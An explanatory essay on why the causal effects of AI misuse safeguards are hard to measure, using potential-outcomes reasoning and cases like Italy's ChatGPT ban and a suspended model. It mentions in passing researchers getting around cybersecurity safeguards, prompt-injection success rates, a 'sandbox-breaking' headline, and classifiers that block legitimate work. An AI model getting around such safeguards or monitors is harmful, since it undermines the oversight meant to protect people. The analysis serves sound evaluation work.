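# Why the effects of AI safeguards are hard to identify causally

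## What does it mean to identify the effect of an AI safeguard?

An AI safeguard is any measure for stopping an AI system from causing or assisting harm. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, filter what users type and what the model writes back, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and reserve some models for customers they have vetted. The effect of a safeguard is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred over the same period without it. Nobody can observe the latter, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to infer it from something they can observe, such as people the safeguard did not reach or the months before it started. Few good comparisons of this kind exist for AI, so researchers have little firm knowledge of how much harm safeguards prevent, even when they clearly block many requests.

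### Kinds of safeguard

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026 by the policy research group GovAI, covers five practices. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model further to decline harmful requests. Once the model is in use, they monitor it and control who has access. They also test for dangerous capabilities before release, which prevents harm only through the decisions that follow, such as a delay or a stricter filter.

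Who runs a model largely determines which of these measures apply to it. When a developer serves a model from its own computers, each request can pass through several layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and a monitor. If the model fails to refuse a harmful request, the output filter may still catch the answer. If both fail, the developer may notice a pattern in the account's activity and close the account.

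An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Because the user controls the computer, the developer's filters and account monitoring no longer apply, and only the safeguards built into the parameters remain. Some of these are easy to remove. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe research in which fewer than 100 training examples undid "unlearning", a family of techniques for suppressing dangerous knowledge in a model. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems harder to undo. The developer cannot recall the model once people have copies.

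The developer of a served model can log requests, alter a filter and count what changes, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot observe in this way what people do with their copies.

### Two outcomes, of which one happens

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the framework that most researchers now use for questions of this kind, and credited it to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take any unit that a safeguard might cover: an account, a firm, a country, a month. Write Y(1) for the harm that comes from that unit if the safeguard is in place, and Y(0) for the harm that comes from it if the safeguard is absent. These are its potential outcomes, and the effect of the safeguard on the unit is

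Y(1) − Y(0),

which is negative when the safeguard reduces harm. A unit either has the safeguard or lacks it, so one of the two numbers is always missing. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

He illustrated it with a light switch and a schoolchild. Someone who flicks a switch feels able to say what it did because the room was dark a second ago and would presumably have stayed dark. That assumption is safe unless the light has been flickering. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot go back and spend the same year on the old one to compare the results.

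AI misuse involves a model and a person, and only the model can be tested repeatedly with and without a safeguard. Engineers can send it the same request with a filter on and then off, which they call an ablation test, and repeat this a thousand times to average out the randomness in its answers. But once the person who sent the request has been refused, no one can observe what they would have done with an answer.

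Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative, so a claim about a safeguard's effect needs to specify that alternative. "Without the filter" might mean with no protection at all, with refusal training still in place, or with last year's filter. In a system with several layers of safeguards, the filter's effect can differ greatly between these alternatives. If refusal training alone stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, then adding a filter that could have stopped 90 by itself stops at most five more.

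### Identification and the amount of data

Researchers can't observe the missing outcome for any single unit, so they usually study the average effect over many units, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over the population. Units with the safeguard provide information about E[Y(1)], and units without it provide information about E[Y(0)]. The effect is identified if that information would be enough to determine it, given stated assumptions and an unlimited amount of the same kind of data. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes identification, which concerns what can be learned from data, from statistical inference, which concerns how to learn it.

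The economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished identification problems from statistical imprecision in 1949. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains why economists have kept this distinction. Statistical imprecision shrinks towards zero as a sample grows, but an identification problem does not change and can be reduced only with better data.

Surveys illustrate the difference. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the American government's Current Population Survey, to which 67.1 percent of households responded in July 2025. Doubling the number of households surveyed would give a more precise estimate of respondents' answers, but it would not reveal how the other third would have answered. Counterfactual outcomes are missing data of the same sort, they argue, and a larger trial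 does not supply them. A different type of data can help, as can an assumption about the missing outcomes.

Here is the problem in a safeguard, with invented numbers. A developer puts a strict filter on the accounts it considers suspicious and leaves the rest alone. Over a year the filtered accounts produce 15 harmful incidents per 10,000 accounts and the others produce 2. An analyst who simply compares them will conclude that the filter adds 13 incidents. In fact the suspicious accounts would have produced 40 without it, so the filter prevented 25. The observed difference mixes the effect on the filtered accounts with the gap that would have existed anyway:

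(15 − 2) = (15 − 40) + (40 − 2), or 13 = −25 + 38.

Data from a thousand times as many accounts would let the analyst estimate the 13 very precisely but would not help estimate the −25, because the 40 would still be missing from the data.

### What a simple comparison requires

Comparing average harm with and without a safeguard correctly measures the safeguard's effect if three conditions hold. These are closely related to the conditions that the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls exchangeability, positivity and consistency.

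The groups have to be comparable, meaning that they would have produced the same average harm if neither had had the safeguard. The suspicious accounts fall far short of this condition. Randomisation meets it, because a coin toss that decides which accounts get the filter is unrelated to what anyone intended to do. The unfiltered accounts then show what the filtered ones would have done without it. Manski thinks scientists may agree on inferring unseen outcomes this way only for an ideal randomised experiment, in which everybody complies and nobody drops out. Most real experiments fall short of that.

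Identifying the effect also requires overlap, which means that comparable cases exist both with and without the safeguard. If a developer releases a new model and its new filter to everyone on the same day, nobody uses either one without the other.

Finally, the comparison needs what Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption, which means that there are no spillovers and no hidden versions of the safeguard. A spillover is an effect on people, models or places where the developer did not apply the safeguard. If a refused user takes the request to an account in the unfiltered group, the harm occurs there, and the filter appears to have prevented misuse that it only moved. Hidden versions arise when one name covers several different safeguards. A developer that retrains its filter every few weeks, or sets it strictly for biology and loosely for fraud, has no single Y(1), and the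 average over all the versions may not describe any of them. Randomisation does not ensure that the assumption holds, because a trial with perfectly balanced groups can still give the wrong answer if the groups affect each other.

### Blocked requests, harm through one model, and harm overall

Much of the disagreement about whether safeguards work comes from people measuring different effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter on one chatbot blocks 1,000 requests for help with fraud in a month.

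A filter's effect on the requests it blocks is the difference between how the system responds to them with the filter and how it would have responded without it. An ablation test, which reruns those requests with the filter off, comes close to measuring this effect. If the filter blocked 1,000 requests and the model would have refused 100 of them anyway, the filter prevented 900 answers.

The filter's effect on harm done with that model is different, because some of the people who asked were only curious, some could not have carried out a fraud with any amount of help, and some rephrased the request and got through on the third attempt. If fraudsters would have completed 60 frauds with the chatbot's help without the filter, and completed 35 with it, the filter reduced the number of frauds completed with the chatbot's help by 25.

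The overall effect is the change in total harm across all models and places. If the culprits committed 20 of those 25 frauds with another chatbot instead, the filter reduced fraud by five.

The figures 900, 25 and 5 are all correct, and a developer will be tempted to quote the 900. It is also the easiest to establish, because engineers can rerun a model but cannot replay a fraudster's decisions. The overall effect need not be the smallest, however. Closing an account might deter someone from fraud altogether, which would extend the benefit beyond the one chatbot. The account might also belong to someone doing useful work. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that enforcement against suspicious users can hinder beneficial safety research, and such losses reduce the overall benefit.

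### The average effect and the single attack

Developers and officials sometimes want to claim that a safeguard prevented one particular attack, not just that it reduced attacks on average. Even an excellent trial would not establish this. Five fewer frauds overall could mean that the filter prevented five and caused none, or that it prevented twelve and caused seven by sending some users to a more helpful tool. The average effect is the same in both cases, and in neither would the trial identify which frauds the filter prevented.

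Holland distinguished measuring the effects of causes from deducing the causes of a given effect, and thought statistics had more to offer on the first. Explaining why an attack never took place is even harder than deducing the causes of one that did, since there is no event to investigate. The developer may have a log in which somebody describes a plan, is refused and stops writing. This is evidence that the refusal prevented an attack, and in some cases it might be persuasive. But the person may have lost interest or found the information in a library, and the log doesn't show what would have happened if the chatbot had answered.

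### Who needs the answer

A developer needs to know a safeguard's effect to decide whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Filters use extra computing power, and removing dangerous knowledge from a model also removes some legitimate uses of it. The developer can measure much of this from computing bills and customer complaints, but the benefit depends on Y(0), the unobserved outcome without the safeguard. The developer will probably be inclined to loosen its safeguards over time, because it keeps getting new evidence of the drawbacks but no equally clear evidence of the benefit. It may also care mainly about harm done with its own model, since it can expect to be blamed for that harm.

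A regulator should care about a safeguard's overall effect, because a victim of fraud is no better off if the fraudster used a rival's chatbot. The same reasoning applies to releasing an open-weight model, which may add risk where a safeguard is meant to reduce it. Bengio and colleagues discuss the "marginal risk" of a release, which is how far it raises the risk to society above what existing models and other technologies already pose. Measuring that also requires a comparison with a world nobody observes, in this case the one without the release. Bengio and colleagues say regulators face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

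The answer also matters to anyone judging a warning after people have acted on it. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon, as Bengio and colleagues recounted that November. Suppose years pass and nobody uses those models in such an attack. One observer will say that the warning was overblown, and another that the safeguards worked. They agree that Y(1) is zero but disagree about Y(0), and each has assumed a value for it. Manski calls contradictory predictions of this type "dueling certitudes". Y(0) would have been observed only if the companies had ignored the warning, so a warning that prompts a strong response may never be tested.

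### How much evidence there is

In a 2026 report reviewing research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues write that a key challenge for policymakers is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses. They add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. For open-weight models, they say a key gap in the evidence is how well technical protections prevent misuse in the real world.

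The same report rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and the risk of misuse. Given the general shortage of evidence, that rating is hard to justify unless it is mainly a claim about requests, for which the evidence is much better. The report's most concrete figures are also about requests. In developers' own tests of models released up to August 2025, attackers succeeded less often over time at prompt injection, which means giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got through about half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues in the 2025 update. These figures measure how well a safeguard withstands a tester. Estimating harm from them would require knowing how many real attackers there are, how hard they try and what they do when they fail.

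The 2025 update attributes the gaps partly to the pace of development, which leaves little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. Slower releases and fuller disclosure would presumably help, but they would not by themselves supply the counterfactual. If a developer published every request its filter blocked in a year, the data would still cover only what happened with the filter in place.

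## What can be compared when everyone gets a model at once?

Most policies leave some control units, meaning people, firms, countries or periods that the policy did not reach and that can be used to estimate what would have happened without it. For example, one state raises its minimum wage while its neighbour does not, or a hospital gives a new drug to half its patients. But a developer that serves a chatbot from its own computers can change it for every user on the same afternoon. After that, nobody is using the old version, so the new one can only be compared with the period before the change.

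### One date for everyone

Suppose a developer switches on a fraud filter worldwide on 1 April. Between March and April, frauds fall from 100 to 80 in France and from 60 to 40 in Italy. The filter may have prevented 20 frauds in each country. It may also have done nothing, if banks had tightened their checks and fraud would have fallen by 20 anyway. Or it may have prevented 50 while some new tool added 30.

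Economists often study changes like this with a two-way fixed effects regression, which would describe the number of frauds in country i and month t as

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here αᵢ stands for whatever is permanently different about the country, γₜ for whatever happened everywhere that month, and εᵢₜ for chance. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the filter is on and 0 if not, so β is the filter's effect. If the filter reached France in April and Italy in June, Dᵢₜ would differ between them in April and May. The regression could then estimate β by comparing the change in fraud in France with the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences. This works if fraud in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the filter.

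With a common date, D is the same in every country, and for any number c

γₜ + βDₜ = (γₜ + cDₜ) + (β − c)Dₜ.

An analyst can therefore take any amount away from the filter's effect, add it to the month terms, and fit the data equally well. Statisticians say the filter is collinear with the month terms. Adding 150 more countries doesn't help, because each one repeats the same before-and-after comparison. Statistical software typically drops a redundant term and estimates the rest. If it drops a month instead of the filter, it will print a value for β that depends on which month it dropped.

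The analyst could leave the month terms out, which assumes that nothing else changed. A milder assumption is that everything else changes gradually, so a sudden jump on 1 April must be due to the filter. That assumption is reasonable for outcomes that respond at once, such as the share of requests the chatbot answers. But frauds take time to carry out and longer for victims to report, so the filter's effect on them would be spread over weeks in which much else could change.

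Newer methods for policies that arrive in different places at different times do not solve this problem. Where every unit eventually receives the policy, *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) limits the analysis to periods in which some group is still waiting for it, and a worldwide switch leaves no such periods. Even a short delay between countries would create some, but people who are waiting may change their behaviour. If Italian fraudsters knew that the filter was coming in June, they might rush to commit their fraud in May, which would make the filter in France look more effective than it was. *Distributional Difference-in-Differences Models with Multiple Time Periods* (2024) suggests that units that never get the policy may be a better comparison in that case.

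### The missing intercept

Chatbot use varies by country, so researchers could compare countries where a chatbot is popular with countries where hardly anyone uses it. If fraud falls further where the chatbot is popular, the filter is probably reducing fraud. But this comparison measures only the difference between the countries, so it misses any effect they share.

Macroeconomists call this the missing intercept problem. Suppose a government increases its spending, mostly in a few regions, and those regions then grow faster than the rest. The taxes that pay for the spending affect every region, and so does any rise in interest rates that follows. Subtracting one region's growth from another's removes both effects. The slope of a regression across regions measures how much a region gains relative to others when it receives more money. The effect on the whole economy is partly in the intercept,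 where it can't be separated from everything else that happened that year.

For the filter, let Eᵢ be the chatbot's popularity in country i, and replace βDₜ in the regression with (λ + βEᵢ)Dₜ. β can be estimated from the data, but λ is collinear with the month terms, as before. Suppose the number of frauds falls by 30 in a country where everyone uses the chatbot and by 10 in a country where nobody does. The filter might have prevented 20 frauds in the first country and none in the second. It might equally have prevented 30 in the first and 10 in the second, because news of it deterred fraudsters everywhere. Or it might have prevented 10 in the first and caused 10 in the second.

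*Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (2015) gives a labour-market example in which an econometrician correctly estimates a slope from differences between units at one time. The econometrician then attributes a change in the intercept to labour demand, when a shock to the whole economy caused it.

Economists respond to the missing intercept in several ways. They can build a model of the whole economy, use regional comparisons to set some of its parameters, and calculate the shared effect from it, but the answer depends on whether the model is right. They can also study a long series of national data containing many separate shocks, or claim only the relative effect. *Stochastic Boundaries in Spatial General Equilibrium* (2025) proposes a way to detect when spillovers between places are large enough to require the full model, and cites work in which accounting for spillovers reversed the sign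 of an estimate.

An equivalent model for AI misuse would have to predict how offenders choose their tools and targets. The record is also short, since ChatGPT launched only in November 2022.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy was an exception to the common date. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data through ChatGPT (*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, 2025). OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored their access on 28 April, after satisfying the Garante on privacy. People in France and Spain had access throughout. Because the Garante acted over privacy, the timing probably had little to do with trends in Italians' work or in misuse, which makes comparisons with other countries more credible.

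Economists used the ban to study how ChatGPT affects people's work. Several looked at GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and reached conflicting results. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered. Their total activity did not change detectably, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

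The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it for more than 36,000 users, and added Spain to the control group. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, apart from a fall in the number of users closing issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these programmers down.

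In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks and found that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4 percent overall and by 15.2 percent among novices, the worst-affected group. They attribute their disagreement with Kreitmeir and Raschky to the earlier paper's short window. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own weekly estimates show a 7.9 percent fall in overall productivity in the first week of April, the week Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The teams also chose different control countries and defined inexperience differently. One team mainly recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while the other counted how much they did. So even with a sudden ban and an obvious control group, economists have not settled whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners.

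Because access returned, researchers can also check whether the effects went away. Productivity returned to its earlier level after the ban. But knowledge sharing, which includes reviewing other people's code and reporting bugs, showed no significant change while ChatGPT was unavailable, then rose to 9.6 percent above its level before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues count this rise as a benefit of access, but Italians also had access before the ban, so it may be due to something else that changed in Italy, or to chance.

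People could also get around the ban with a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. On 3 April, the first working day after the ban began, the search measure was 52.2 percentage points above this estimate, and it averaged 20.6 points above it over the week. They had no daily data on VPN use, but they did for Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent, while use of its ordinary ones barely changed.

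Leaks like these usually shrink an estimate, because some people in the banned group still have the chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore read their results as a lower bound. That would be right if getting around the ban took no effort, but in 2023 they had suggested that Italians' output fell because they were busy getting around it. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had adopted VPNs by then, but searches for VPNs jumped that week.

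Even so, the ban did change what people used. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts covering the same firm, so that news about the firm would affect both. The Italian analysts used AI less during the ban, according to measures for detecting AI-written text, and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts.

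The missing intercept can be a problem even with a national ban, as an earlier working paper from the same team shows. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed Italian firms by around 9 percent. This difference doesn't show how much Italian firms lost on average. The more exposed firms might have lost 9 percent while the less exposed firms lost nothing, or they might have lost 4 percent while the less exposed firms gained 5.

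The control countries also changed. OpenAI made its new privacy information available to users across Europe, and in some cases beyond it, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). After that, researchers could not use France and Spain to estimate what would have happened without those changes. iubenda's *OpenAI to lift ban on ChatGPT in Italy?* describes how OpenAI also added a date-of-birth check at sign-up and blocked registration by children under thirteen. Anyone studying harm to Italian children in May 2023 would therefore have to separate the effect of the chatbot's return from the effect of the age check.

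### Access to a model and the safeguards on it

The Italian ban on ChatGPT cannot isolate the effect of safeguards, because it removed the chatbot and its safeguards together. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Garante's order applied to the ChatGPT service in Italy and not to the underlying model. Researchers could in principle still use the ban to study misuse, for instance by comparing the number of scam emails in Italian and French. However, scammers who target Italians need not live in Italy, so many of them would have kept access to ChatGPT.

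Suppose Italy would have 100 frauds without ChatGPT and 104 with it. A perfect study of the ban would find that access to ChatGPT, with its safeguards, adds four frauds. To find the effect of the safeguards, researchers would also need to know how many frauds there would be if Italians had ChatGPT without them. That number could be 105, in which case the safeguards prevent one fraud, or 150, in which case they prevent 46. Researchers can't learn the number from the ban. Cutting off access is itself a safeguard, and a ban can show how well it works, but developers mostly need to know how well filters and refusal training work on models that people can still use.

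#### Grok's image editing

The restrictions on the chatbot Grok come closer to the comparison researchers need. In January 2026, after users made sexualised pictures of real people with Grok's image editing, its developer xAI limited the feature, first to paying users and then by country. People who lost image editing could still use the rest of the chatbot, so researchers could compare the images made by users with and without the restriction.

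The restriction to paying users makes a poor experiment because anyone could switch groups by subscribing. Say free users had been making 100 abusive images a day and paying users 50. After the change, free users make none, but some of them subscribe and make 30, which raises the paying users' total to 80. The true reduction is 70 images a day. A difference-in-differences estimate would put it at 130, because it adds the rise of 30 among paying users to the fall of 100 among free users, and so counts the images that moved to paid accounts as a further reduction.

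The limits by country look more promising than the limits by subscription, because people can't move to another country as easily as they can subscribe. But a company is likely to restrict a function first where laws are strict or regulators are angry, and the police and the press there may also be acting against the same images. An image made in a country without the restriction may also harm a person in a country with it. The restrictions reportedly worked imperfectly too, so some people in the restricted group may still have had the function, which is the same problem as with the Italian VPNs.

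#### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it worldwide three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and that the American government responded with export controls. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. If it had been able to check, Americans would have kept the model while everyone else lost it, which would have given researchers a comparison like Italy's on a much larger scale.

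All users lost Fable 5 on the same date and regained it on 1 July, so no group kept access for comparison. The period before the suspension is a poor control because the model had been available for only three days. Researchers could compare keen early users with people who had hardly tried it, but this would miss any effect common to both groups. The timing is also less useful for identifying effects than in the Italian case, because the government acted in response to a weakness in the safeguards. News of that weakness may have encouraged people to look for others.

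The model returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that it stops the technique Amazon found in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This change in safeguards again reached everyone at once. Anthropic also limited many subscribers to using Fable 5 for half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and invited security researchers to report new ways around its safeguards. If attacks using Fable 5 had fallen in early July, any of these measures could have been responsible.

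It is easier to compare the model's answers before and after. The benchmarking group BridgeMind reran its coding tests and reported that the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. BridgeMind blamed the classifier for sending too many tasks to the older model. Nobody had independently verified the scores. Even if they are right, they measure how much worse the classifier makes the model for legitimate programmers, not how many attacks it prevents.

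#### Models for selected organisations

Sometimes a developer gives a model only to organisations it trusts. In 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI with the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. The later Claude Mythos 5 is the most interesting case for measuring safeguards, because it shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released both on the same day, but gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. So for a few days in June, and again from July, different people used the same underlying model with different safeguards.

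Anthropic chose the partners because it trusted them. After the suspension, Mythos 5 went back to vetted American organisations working in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). If none of them attacks anyone, we would learn very little about what the general public would do with the same model. The comparison fails for lack of overlap, since the people most likely to misuse Mythos 5 cannot get it.

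Selective access is better suited to measuring benefits. Researchers could check whether organisations with Mythos 5 fix security flaws faster than similar organisations without it. The developer's choice of partners could still bias the comparison, because it may favour organisations that were already good at security. A developer with more suitable applicants than places could solve this by drawing lots. The comparison would also understate the model's benefits, because when a partner finds a flaw in widely used software and the supplier fixes it, organisations without the model become safer too.

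## Why do safeguards and new capabilities arrive together?

Developers usually test how dangerous a model is to decide how strong its safeguards should be. The models with the strongest safeguards are therefore also the ones that could do the most harm, and anyone who compares them with earlier models will confuse the effects of the safeguards with the effects of the new capabilities.

Doctors create the same problem when they give the strongest drug to the sickest patients. Suppose 20 percent of those patients die, compared with 5 percent of patients on a milder drug. The strong drug looks more dangerous, even though 40 percent of the sickest patients might have died without it. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, where the indication is whatever led the doctor to prescribe the drug. In the example of the strict filter on suspicious accounts, the indication was the developer's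 suspicion. For a new model, it is the model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Safeguards that depend on capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. For a model at the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it thought that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. So it expected the models it had released without these stronger safeguards to do little severe harm anyway.

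Anthropic reached a similar point a month later with Claude Opus 4. It had released all its earlier models under a baseline set of protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). It launched Opus 4 under ASL-3, which adds stronger defences against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out the need for more protection because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to such weapons.

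OpenAI released its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026 and has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved the safeguards, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began the release two days later. Other developers have similar policies. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

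### The model nobody releases

Suppose 2 percent of attempts to misuse an old model succeed. A new model would raise the rate to 10 percent, but the developer adds safeguards that hold it to 4 percent.

| | Without the new safeguards | With the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | never released |
| New model | never released | 4% |

An analyst with perfect records would find that the success rate rose by two points when the safeguards came in. In fact they cut it by six:

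4 − 2 = (10 − 2) + (4 − 10), or 2 = 8 − 6.

The 10 percent belongs in an empty cell of the table because the data lack overlap. Overlap requires that models at each level of capability have some chance of having the safeguards and some chance of not having them, but the developer's policy is to apply the safeguards to every dangerous model and no weak ones.

Filling the empty cell by extrapolating from weaker models can hide the effect of safeguards. Say the last three models had success rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent, and the developer added safeguards to the new model after tests showed an unusually large jump in capability. The rate doubled each time, so the analyst predicts 4 percent for the new model without safeguards, observes 4 percent with them, and concludes that they did nothing. But because of the jump, the rate without safeguards would probably have been higher than 4 percent.

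Economists can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect by comparing cases just above a threshold with cases just below it, which should be alike in everything except the treatment. A developer releases too few models for this to work well, and it relies partly on expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic came closer to creating a useful comparison with Opus 4. It adopted ASL-3 protections before it had determined that the model needed them, and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Removing them would have let researchers study the same model with and without the protections. But Anthropic would have removed them only from a model it had judged less dangerous, so researchers would have learned little about models above the threshold.

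Some dangerous models reach users with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model it rates Critical for its ability to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. As with Claude Mythos 5, these customers are probably among the people least likely to misuse it. Open-weight models are a more promising exception. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that they were less than a year behind the leading closed models. Researchers could wait for an open-weight model as capable as the protected one and try to find out how people use it. But defenders would have had months by then to fix the flaws such a model can find, so it might do less harm than the protected model would have done if launched without safeguards.

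### Safeguards launched as a bundle

Even if the analyst learned the 10 percent, the six-point reduction would be the combined effect of everything the developer introduced at once. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen and slower monitors that review conversations afterwards. It also paid outsiders to report weaknesses, hired firms to watch criminal forums, and prepared to retrain the classifiers quickly when someone bypassed them. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, and to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky. It also limited access to the most advanced cyber functions and, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes, extended monitoring to all external use of the model with tools.

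Dividing the credit among these measures is difficult even with complete data, because the effect attributed to each one depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a new model has a filter and account monitoring. The success rate is 10 percent with neither, 5 percent with the filter alone, 6 percent with monitoring alone, and 4 percent with both. If the developer adds the filter first, the filter lowers the rate by five percentage points and monitoring lowers it by one. If the developer adds monitoring first, monitoring lowers it by four and the filter by two. With ten safeguards there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and the developer normally releases only one.

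OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company judges whether its protections are sufficient in combination. That seems sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but it is less helpful for deciding which protections to keep. Keeping all of them has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

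### Safeguards that keep changing

Anthropic changed the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable at least three times in about five months. Fable 5.1 came out in September, after the new classifier in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and says that Anthropic decided to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. The biological safeguards stayed the same.

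Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing it blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The classifiers may be blocking fewer harmless requests or missing more harmful ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would favour the first explanation. But the model changed at the same time as the classifiers, so either could be the cause of a later rise or fall in attacks.

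A trial of "Fable's safeguards" that ran from June to November would have averaged over four versions, three of them obsolete by the end. Medical software has the same problem, though it changes more slowly. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) covers programs that alert doctors when a patient may be developing a condition such as sepsis. Researchers can randomise hospitals to use the program or not, but its makers keep updating it. The paper derives what a trial of the old version implies about a new one, usually as bounds, which are the best and worst results consistent with the data and the paper's assumptions.

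They assume that a patient's outcome depends on the patient, the program's output (an alert or no alert), and the program's overall performance, because doctors pay more attention to a reliable program. They also assume that, for any given output, better performance never makes the outcome worse, and that outcomes lie within known limits. The last assumption is that there is a neutral output, such as no alert, after which doctors behave as if they had no program.

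We can try the same reasoning on a filter, treating letting a request through as the neutral output. Suppose that in a trial, an unfiltered chatbot received 1,000 dangerous requests, which led to 100 incidents, and a filtered chatbot received 1,000 similar requests. Each request can cause at most one incident. The developer then replaces the filter with a more accurate one that nobody has tested in a trial.

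| Requests | Incidents with no filter | Possible incidents with the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| 600 that both filters block | 60 | 0 to 6 |
| 300 that the new filter lets through | 30 | 30 |
| 100 that only the new filter blocks | 10 | 0 to 100 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 30 to 136 |

The 600 requests led to six incidents under the old filter, and should lead to no more than six under the more accurate one. The unfiltered group shows what happens to the 300 requests that get through. But nobody in the trial blocked the last 100, so they could lead to anywhere from 0 to 100 incidents. The new filter could therefore do anything from preventing 70 incidents to adding 36.

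Most of this range comes from the seemingly far-fetched possibility that blocking a request causes an incident. *Just Trial Once* suggests that researchers could sometimes assume that alerts do no harm. If blocking a request never causes an incident, the last group can produce at most ten incidents, and the new filter prevents between 54 and 70. The assumption is less safe if blocked users turn to a more helpful tool.

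Researchers can partly check the main assumptions if the trial includes at least two versions that differ in quality. Where both versions give the same output, patients with the better version should do at least as well. If they do worse, an assumption is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several versions in one trial. In their simulation, the version that predicted disease most accurately did not save the most patients, because many of its alerts went to patients who had little to gain from them. Similarly, a filter could score well on a benchmark by blocking requests that would never have led to harm.

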